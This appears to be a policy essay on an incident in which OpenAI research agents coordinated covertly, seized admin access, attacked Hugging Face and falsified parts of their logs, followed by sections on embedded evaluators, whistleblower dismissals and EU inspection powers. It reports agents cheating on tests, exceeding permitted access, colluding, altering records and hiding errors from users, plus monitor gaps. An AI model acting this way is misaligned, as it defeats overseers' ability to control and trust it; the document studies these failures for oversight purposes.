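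After their second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. On the third visit, they worked out how the large group projects had developed and learned that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If they had published after the second visit, their account would have lacked two of its main findings, though as far as they could tell, nobody had deliberately withheld either.

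### What OpenAI decided

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It chose the start date because an agent first gained administrator access to the software service that day, and the end date because the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. The investigators could not confirm when an agent first gained this access, since that too was out of scope. Nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later, and they saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the service and erased the messages on it.

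The parties also agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned and whether they hid anything. Six resembled questions that METR had already published for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour. It had, because impossible tasks drive agents to look for ways to cheat.

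The investigation left out several of METR's standard questions: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident. An overseer deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next model would probably care more about these questions than about most of the seven. Blue Bell's directors would have left a similar gap if they had hired an inspector to describe one week of contamination in detail without asking whether it had happened before or who had known.

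OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. To protect its intellectual property, it limited the report to 30 raw quotations from chains of thought, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased the rest and marked where they had done so, but readers can't check the paraphrases against the originals. OpenAI also removed some details of how the research model was trained and used, which might have helped outsiders understand why it behaved as it did.

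The investigators' one protection against misleading cuts was a statement on the first page about whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text doesn't acknowledge. They wrote that it had not. A missing or heavily qualified statement would count against OpenAI, as with the plant manager's hygiene certificate. But readers have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

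### Records that the agents had altered

Agents don't normally write their own action logs, but some of these agents wrote parts of theirs. In at least 96 of the transcripts, or roughly 7%, an agent made parts of the record differ from what happened. The true number is probably somewhat higher, since the search missed several cases the investigators knew about.

The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were all small and obvious, because the agents were still testing whether falsification was possible. The agents often explained what they were attempting in the accompanying reasoning. Wijk and colleagues also looked for subtler cases and for agents that had rewritten earlier parts of their transcripts, and found neither. They can't rule these out, because a successful falsification might leave no trace. But they argue that agents would probably have produced some intermediate cases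 before managing a perfect forgery.

OpenAI, however, states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The investigators found altered results in transcripts OpenAI had given them. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither report explains the difference.

Investigators can guard against a falsified log by comparing it with records the agents could not reach. Hugging Face, for example, kept its own records and reported cutting off the attackers on 13 July, the same day that agents in the transcripts began to complain that their access no longer worked. Outsiders had no comparable source for events that took place entirely inside OpenAI.

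### AI analysts reading about AI agents

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, since many ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 5 million tokens, or about 3.75 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours for each transcript and more than 160 working years for all of them.

The investigators had AI analysts running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These analysts searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, followed up what they found, and wrote more than a thousand pages. The investigators checked selected passages by hand. They discovered that one AI analyst had left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and that another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They expect that they missed other errors.

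The analysts also tended to see events from the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that wrote up the case did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the write-up, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

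GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, which made its analysis harder to trust. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the analysis, but they acknowledge that they might have missed some, and that reading about agents helping each other could have encouraged GPT-5.6 Sol to do the same. The agents had not written their reasoning for the investigators, but the investigators learned most of what it contained from reports that another AI wrote for them, so they still depended on what an AI told them. Automated summaries had already caused a milder form of this problem in Anthropic's test with planted saboteurs.

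Some findings depend on these analysts more than others. A simple text search identified the agents that had used the board, and anyone with the data could repeat it. The figure of 700 attackers relies on GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of what each agent was doing, but breaking into another company's servers is fairly easy to recognise. The claim that agents rarely thought about deceiving humans depends most on the analysts, because a reader sympathetic to the agents would be likely to overlook passages about deception. A second set of analysts built on another company's model would have been a useful check, though two models can miss the same things.

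### The price of being invited back

OpenAI had invited the investigators in. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR's work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from letting outsiders investigate future incidents. They admit that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. They don't say which judgment calls, so readers can't correct for them. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on their drafts.

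A director who can learn about a plant only when its manager agrees to talk faces the same choice. If she embarrasses him in front of the board, he may tell her less next year, so she may soften her wording now to hear more later. Unlike the board in Adams and Ferreira's model, METR couldn't take any decision away from the company it was studying, which may be part of the reason OpenAI shared so much. But the report could still damage OpenAI's reputation, so the company had some reason to be careful about what the investigators published.

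Wijk and colleagues stand by their substantive conclusions on the questions in scope. They describe OpenAI as very forthcoming and call the investigation an excellent precedent because it brought in outsiders while the company was still working out what had happened. OpenAI twice gave them more data and time than it had first agreed to, which made the report more thorough each time.

Critics replied that three people with a list of agreed questions were too few for an incident of this size, and that an investigation isn't independent if the company can edit the result and decline the next visit. Some want investigators more like those for US air crashes, whose access doesn't depend on an airline's consent.

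The report gives some reason to think that OpenAI did not control its conclusions. It discloses the poor coverage of the early transcripts, the falsified records and a motive that differs from the one OpenAI gave, none of which a company would be eager to publicize. The criticism is much harder to answer when it concerns the investigation's scope. Investigators can report honestly on every question they are allowed to ask and still not give the public the answers it most needs. Even a fully honest account of July's messages would not reveal what OpenAI's staff knew in May.

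### What OpenAI's own report adds

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as the investigators' report, and it covers much of what they could not.

| Subject | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs in May and June | Almost entirely out of scope | Covered |
| Number of agents involved | About 1,200 on the board and 700 in the attack | No total in the main account |
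| How agents reasoned and persuaded each other | Covered in detail | Covered briefly |
| What agents did inside Hugging Face | Outlined | Covered in detail |
| Attacks on OpenAI's systems after 13 July | Out of scope | Covered |
| How training encouraged the behaviour | Out of scope | Covered |
| OpenAI's response and planned changes | Out of scope | Covered |

Some of the material reflects badly on OpenAI. Agents began leaving each other messages on 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed the messages and unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software service as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, they discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The tests resumed two days later.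 OpenAI writes that its leaders in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the messages, and concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

According to the report, on 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. That model belonged to the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about six weeks later, though OpenAI stresses that their later training differed.

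OpenAI's findings on training may be the most useful for preventing another incident. It searched old chains of thought and found that cheating had become more common during the training that led to the research model, and that agents had sometimes earned rewards for it. In one of the training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious kind rose sharply. The outside investigators were not able to test any of these findings. OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was working as OpenAI's adviser.

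Information moved mostly from the outside investigators to OpenAI. OpenAI read and commented on drafts of the outside report and drew on the investigation for its own report. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their job did not include confirming its claims. This may be why the published reports still disagree about the agents' motive and the altered logs.

Almost everything the two teams reconstructed was available as text while the events were happening. OpenAI had systems for monitoring chains of thought, but it had concentrated them on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research tests like this one. The agents wrote about their plans for days before an ordinary security alert about unusual account activity finally prompted OpenAI to respond on 19 July.

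OpenAI has since extended the monitoring, and claims that the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents described their actions so openly. But OpenAI made the changes after learning what these agents had written. A fairer test would be to run the monitor on a mix of ordinary transcripts and transcripts of an incident its designers had never seen, and have an outsider count the alarms.

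## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack arrived at OpenAI more than two weeks after it ended. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company while it trains, tests and uses its models, and who might therefore notice such behaviour as it develops. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's monitors and procedures as much as on the model, and that an outsider can't assess those safeguards by sending a model questions.

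Until recently, developers chose much of what outside assessors saw or published. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic supplied much of the evidence, including results from its own tests and audits. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, but each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let evaluators work inside the company, on quite different terms.

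### Anthropic's three levels of access

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, this access is roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

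METR is at the highest of three levels that Anthropic is developing:

1. Evaluators at the first level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report at this level.
2. Evaluators at the second level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
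3. Evaluators at the third level have near-employee access, with publication rights similar to those at the second.

At Anthropic, the evaluators who see the most also need the least permission to publish, whereas the friendly-boards model suggests that developers will be most open with the least powerful evaluators. But Anthropic still decides what to release, so METR threatens its control much less than a tough board threatens a CEO's control.

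Model architecture is one of the protected categories, along with customer data and legally privileged information. CNA describes all three as off limits to METR, but UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, describes them as information that Anthropic can remove from METR's reports. This difference would matter if Anthropic built a model with recurrent depth, the technique that OpenAI reportedly used in Astra. If METR could see the design but not publish it, it could still take the design into account and warn that monitoring would become harder. Without access to the design, METR would have to infer the change from the model's behaviour.

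Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks. An examiner who is there every day learns what normal work looks like, and the bank can't prepare specially for a visit. A bank can't send its examiners away, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. But METR can publish its findings, which bank examiners usually keep confidential.

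Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks Anthropic's arrangement compares poorly with bank supervision. Large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. Six people with employee-level access also have as many documents to read as an employee does, and Krell expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up.

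How much this matters depends on how many documents reveal a problem. Suppose Anthropic's staff produced 2,000 relevant documents a week and each of the six evaluators could read 40. Together they would read 240, or 12%. If a problem appeared in only one document, they would have a 12% chance of reading it. If it appeared in ten, their chance of reading at least one would be 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. These figures assume they choose documents at random, which is a poor way to search. An engineer who suggests looking at a particular training run from March could save them weeks. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, which may help more than adding several evaluators to read documents.

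### What the four evaluators examine at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. It chose four organisations, and gave each a different subject:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main material |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints (versions saved partway through training), training data, test results, monitoring systems and behaviour they flagged |
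| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that its own tests may have missed, and how well its monitors work | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts, and OpenAI's written safety arguments |
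| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The models' internals, read with Goodfire's own platform |

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce agreed to a six-week engagement starting in early December, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Transluce also expects to study how OpenAI uses its test results in deciding whether a model is ready for release. METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. When OpenAI announced the agreements, it and METR were still discussing the scope of METR's second assessment, which will examine the monitors.

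Goodfire is the only one of the four whose announced job is to analyse models' internals. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to debug and align models. Goodfire will also publish some findings. This work may well make OpenAI less dependent on its models' statements about themselves. It does much less to reduce outsiders' dependence on OpenAI, since they will learn only what Goodfire makes public. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

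Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Most of the agents in the July incident ran on an unreleased model, so a Transluce evaluator who had been present and noticed their plans could not have published her findings about that model under these terms. She could have told the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details these restrictions and says Transluce will report what further access it requested, whether OpenAI granted it, and how any refusal affected the conclusions.

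### What an employee tells Apollo

Apollo's evaluators can discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI selects these employees, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. They must also keep a record of formal conversations.

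Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in these conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that an OpenAI training run in the spring rewarded a model for hiding its errors, and that the team noticed but let the run finish. If the evaluator can find the rewards in the training records, she can publish the finding without relying on anyone's word, although OpenAI may ask her to remove some of the evidence. But Apollo has access only to agreed models and periods. If that access doesn't cover the spring run, or if nobody wrote down that the team had noticed, she has to ask OpenAI for an attestation.

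An attested statement is a self-report, because OpenAI decides whether to make it. The engineer's account was valuable because he didn't speak for the company, but by the time readers see it, the company has approved it. An attested statement is still better than an ordinary company statement in one respect, because Apollo chose the question and has already heard an answer from someone who was there. OpenAI would take a considerable risk by signing something Apollo had reason to think was false.

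There is a reasonable case for some rule of this kind, because one engineer may not know that another team corrected the rewards the next day, and a published rumour could do unfair damage. But OpenAI could correct mistakes by commenting on a draft, as it did with the outside report on the Hugging Face attack, without having the power to keep an employee's account out of the report.

The right to report a refusal limits the damage, because readers can draw conclusions from the refusal, as the directors did when the plant manager withheld his hygiene certificate. How much they can conclude depends on how often OpenAI refuses for harmless reasons. Suppose Apollo asks for 20 attestations, ten about damaging facts and ten about innocuous ones. If OpenAI refuses eight of the damaging ones and one of the innocuous ones, eight of the nine refusals conceal something damaging. If it instead refuses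 five of the innocuous ones, to protect trade secrets, only eight of the 13 refusals do. OpenAI would also rightly refuse to attest to anything untrue, and a reader who sees only the refusal can't tell whether that was the reason.

Apollo could make refusals more informative by asking narrow questions. If it asked whether any training run since March had rewarded a model for hiding errors, the answer would give a competitor almost nothing to copy, so OpenAI would have trouble explaining a refusal on commercial grounds. It would also help if Apollo published how many attestations it had requested and how many OpenAI had declined.

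A visible refusal can't help with questions Apollo never thought to ask. If an employee outside the authorised group wanted to warn the evaluators privately, the rules would expose him to OpenAI before he could explain what was wrong.

OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, nearly everything about how a leading company trains its models is confidential, so OpenAI will usually have a permitted reason for redacting an unfavourable finding. Apollo can say how a redaction affects its conclusions. Readers would then know Apollo's verdict and that some evidence was missing, but would have to trust Apollo about the rest.

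### Four claims and one training run

The design of Apollo's assessment follows a proposal that it made before the agreement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the result publicly. It warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. OpenAI has given Apollo four claims to assess:

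1. Training did not reward models for subversion, which here means undermining the alignment or control of themselves or their successors.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Specific claims make it harder for a company to fall back on vague assurances later. But a developer that helps choose the claims can leave out an awkward one. METR can decide what to look for within a training run, which partly makes up for this.

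A single clear case would disprove the third claim, but finding none in a sample wouldn't prove it. If a model attempted subversion in a share *p* of transcripts, the chance of finding no attempts in *n* randomly chosen ones would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 3,000 transcripts, that chance is 5% when *p* is about 1 in 1,000. So if Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and found no attempts, it could be fairly confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, provided it would recognise an attempt. A million transcripts could still contain close to 1,000 attempts.

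Evaluators can learn things from training records that they can't learn from transcripts. OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. An evaluator with only the finished model might never see such notes. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports a related argument by John Steidley of Palisade Research that only this kind of access can show whether developers trained a model to do well on a test of whether it resists shutdown.

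By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about what the agreement covered. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking.

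Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so outsiders can't tell exactly where the limit lies. If Meinke is right, the limit would seriously weaken the assessment. Records from one stage of training could help Apollo test whether that stage rewarded subversion, but they would show very little about what models had done when OpenAI's staff used them for ordinary work. Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

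The dispute also shows one of Apollo's terms in practice. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls it essential that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, an auditor might have had to accept the narrower scope quietly, or mention it only months later in an appendix.

### Altman's pledge and the companies' reasons for limits

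On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Critics think the November agreements fall well short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale and earlier worked on METR's study of complicated hints, told reporters that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes her asking readers to imagine being an employee who could discuss company business only with pre-approved colleagues.

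They seem right about the wording of the pledge. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and METR's terms at Anthropic show that a competitor could offer more. Mowshowitz agrees but is glad that the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the evaluators are credible. OpenAI presents the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that it and other AI companies signed in September. The accord's standard, independent assessments of safety controls, is lower than the one Altman set.

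OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

A more basic reason for limits is that Anthropic and OpenAI fear for their trade secrets. Two days before Anthropic's announcement, Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, described how this fear had led both companies to seek significant control over publication. They also worry that an evaluator could take what she learned to a competitor. These fears are reasonable, because a good training method may be worth billions and evaluators do change jobs. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, competitors would value knowing precisely how a company rewards its models, and Apollo needs the same information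 to judge whether training encouraged subversion.

Secrecy about a method justifies restricting who sees it and what evaluators publish about it. It is a weaker reason for keeping evaluators out of Slack, since a company could let them read Slack on its own machines under the same confidentiality rules as its staff. METR made a similar proposal on 14 October, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

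### Who pays the evaluators, and who chooses them

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies supply access and free use of their models. Transluce also takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

Other evaluators have more to gain from the companies they work with. Goodfire sells interpretability tools to AI developers. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it still has reason to stay on good terms with its customers. Anthropic is working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. Accenture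 also helps to bring Claude to business customers, under a collaboration that it and Anthropic announced with Amazon's cloud business in March 2024 and expanded in December 2025. If Faculty found a serious flaw in Claude, the flaw would be in a product that its parent company helps to sell.

Accounting firms have faced the same conflict for decades. US law now bars them from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, but no comparable rule covers Faculty's work on Claude.

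Refusing payment doesn't remove every incentive to be gentle, as METR's admission about its August report shows. METR depends on access, and Anthropic and OpenAI choose who gets it. Still, in May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI research, and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected that a staff survey had a small sample and questions too coarse to show much about overall risk. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. This one case doesn't show how Anthropic would react to a finding that threatened a release, but it is better evidence of METR's independence than its refusal of payment.

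### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on the 2025 paper that warned that chain-of-thought monitoring could be fragile. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes he was really dismissed for his months of warnings about the loss of monitorability. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as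 an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denies sharing any.

OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement reproduced in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. They described a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed in their public letter, and said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

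Outsiders can't tell who is right. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not elaborate on its reasons, and the researchers have an obvious interest in how people see their departure. Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but five weeks after the letter OpenAI announced its agreement with METR.

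The dismissals may affect evaluators whichever account is correct. An employee who considers telling an evaluator about a problem must guess which remarks OpenAI would treat as a breach of trust. He may lose his job if he guesses wrong, and his silence would probably never be discovered. The researchers wrote that their dismissals had already made former colleagues afraid. OpenAI's list of authorised employees reduces this uncertainty, since people on it know they may talk to Apollo. But they also know that evaluators must record who said what in formal conversations, which is unlikely to encourage anyone with bad news to speak. Private interviews like those METR proposed would protect employees better.

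### The tools, and the first results

Embedded evaluators still do much of their reading on the developer's equipment. METR's staff at Anthropic use company hardware and internal systems. Apollo works on OpenAI's machines and uses OpenAI's tools and computing power for its tests. Transluce also uses devices that OpenAI supplies, but can run some of its own software and tests on the available models, while Goodfire brings its own platform.

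This matters even if the developer hasn't tampered with the tool. An evaluator who looks only at behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged will miss whatever the monitors missed. METR can also sample transcripts from OpenAI's training run, so it can look for misconduct that the monitors didn't flag. If it read 500 transcripts that the monitors had passed and found misconduct in five, that would suggest the monitors were missing misconduct in about 1% of the transcripts they passed, or about 10,000 in a million.

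Using the developer's machines also makes it harder for evaluators to keep their tests secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, point out that evaluators, like developers, need privacy, partly to protect test questions that developers haven't seen. A developer with a copy of a test could train its next model to pass it, either deliberately or by accidentally including the questions in the training data.

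Some results from a pilot inside OpenAI, which preceded the November agreements, appeared on 22 October. METR and Redwood Research had each sent one researcher to examine the company's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI's staff accompanied both researchers on site and that their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. Under the November agreements, METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI can discuss redactions in public but can't reveal the removed material. Nobody had announced a date for Apollo's report by early December.

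OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed every flaw they found in the safeguards it actually uses. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

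## Legal rights to inspect a model

Most large US companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Section 220 of the state's corporation law lets any director examine the company's books and records "for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position", without waiting for managers to report to her. If the company refuses, she can ask a court to order it. A Blue Bell director could have used this right to get the listeria results, but only if she had thought to ask for them.

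Shareholders have a narrower right. They need a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, and since Delaware amended its law in 2025 they can usually get only a fixed list of formal documents, including board minutes, papers the board received and recent annual accounts. The Blue Bell shareholder used this right to obtain the minutes that barely mentioned sanitation. But managers prepared many of these documents for the board, so shareholders mostly see the same self-reports that the directors read.

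Directors also have limited reason to investigate. Under Section 141(e), a director is "fully protected in relying in good faith" on the company's records and on what its officers report. But in *Marchand*, the Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholder's claim go ahead because the board had apparently made no effort to set up a system to monitor food safety.

These rights belong to people with a formal position in the company, so a regulator who wants to examine an AI model needs a separate law.

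### What the EU can demand

In May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, still depended on AI companies to volunteer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* describes OpenAI offering access to a cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no such offer. On 2 August the Commission gained powers to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. It now has four main powers:

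1. **Ask for information.** *Article 91*, as the European Commission publishes it, covers the documents that the Act requires developers to keep and "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance".
2. **Evaluate the model.** Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, its AI Office can do this when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is an interface through which other software can use the model.
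3. **Request changes.** Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, it can ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Impose fines.** The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer risks a fine if it refuses access or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

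A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. The €15 million figure is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Article 92 mentions source code but not weights or activations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is more specific. Under it, the Commission may request access to the weights, to the computers that host the model, and "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". It may also request "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", which is more than OpenAI gave any of its four embedded evaluators.

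The regulation doesn't mention activations or chain of thought. This may not matter much, because an inspector with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and record both. But the access has to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and the Commission must specify in each decision what it wants. A vague decision would let a developer dispute what it must provide.

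The Commission also has to find experts who can use the access. When it judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer, or with another developer, over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. However, many of the people with the most experience of examining leading models gained it under agreements with the companies that built them, so the Commission may have to choose between more experienced experts and more independent ones.

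The European Commission's experts must keep sensitive information confidential, whereas METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic, subject to redactions. So even if an EU inspection freed the Commission from relying on what a developer says, the public might still have to rely on the Commission's account.

### What the Commission has used so far

By early December 2026 the Commission had used only the first of these powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests from late August. In one, the Commission asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

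On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that she still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and Virkkunen said the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

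The company's answer to such a request is still a self-report. The threat of a fine discourages lies and omissions, but the company can't report what it never noticed. OpenAI's security staff saw signs of its agents' message board in June and advised that there was no need to stop the agents, so an honest reply written that week might have reassured the Commission.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission may not have been ready to inspect a model, since etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that it was still building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on developers'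 statements alone.

The Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts some research activities, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model during an internal test. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act extends. If the exemption is broad, the EU might have no right to inspect the models that caused the most trouble, even though it could inspect the ones that customers use.

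### Access under the EU Code of Practice

The Act leaves developers to work out how to assess and reduce serious risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led, sets out a more detailed way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. This reduces the company's paperwork and legal uncertainty.

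The Code comes closer than the Act to naming the model internals that overseers would need to inspect. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the relevant appendices, which require signatories to give independent outside evaluators "adequate access". The examples include activations, gradients, chains of thought, logits (the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token) and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

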